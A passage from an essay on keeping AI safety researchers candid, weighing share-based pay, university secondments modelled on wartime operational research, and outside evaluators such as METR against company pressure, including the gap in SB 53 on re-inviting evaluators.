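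Whistleblower laws can reduce only the first of these losses. The second comes from owning part of the company whose products she assesses, and Anthropic doesn't allow the outsiders who review its Risk Reports to hold such an interest. A company could pay its safety researchers more in cash and less in shares. It could also promise that shares would keep arriving for a year after it dismissed anyone who had made a formal safety objection, unless an independent arbitrator found serious misconduct. Researchers would know about either arrangement in advance, so it would help them speak up while a decision was still open. But researchers paid less in shares might move to teams that gained more from the company's growth.

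### University posts and outside employers

Dyson thought Blackett's university job let him speak freely. OpenAI now has a similar arrangement for economists. Its Economist in Residence programme brings in academics, including an associate professor at Northwestern University, to lead their own research part-time. If the company disliked their findings, they would still have a salary and a career.

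A safety researcher in a similar post, as a part-time visitor, would be less likely than a full-time employee to hear that a release date has moved or that an engineer has noticed something odd. Academics also need to publish, so a company that reviews their papers has a different kind of power over them. Blackett did not need to publish his Admiralty work because he had already made his name in physics. A secondment would protect candour better if the university and the company agreed beforehand which results the researcher could publish and how long the company could delay them. After the war the RAF found it hard to exchange scientists with universities because the techniques kept changing, and AI techniques change faster.

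Outside evaluators are a more practical place for these researchers to work. Cunningham went to METR after leaving OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, and Benton was about to join it when he wrote his essay. These employers make it easier for researchers still at AI companies to resign. They also resemble the American Navy's wartime group, whose scientists went to commands and then returned to an employer that the local commander did not control.

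That independence is incomplete, because a company can refuse to invite an evaluator back. SB 53 does not forbid this, even if the company does it because it disliked the evaluator's report. An agreement made in advance that guaranteed evaluators access for two or three years, whatever they found, would remove much of this pressure.
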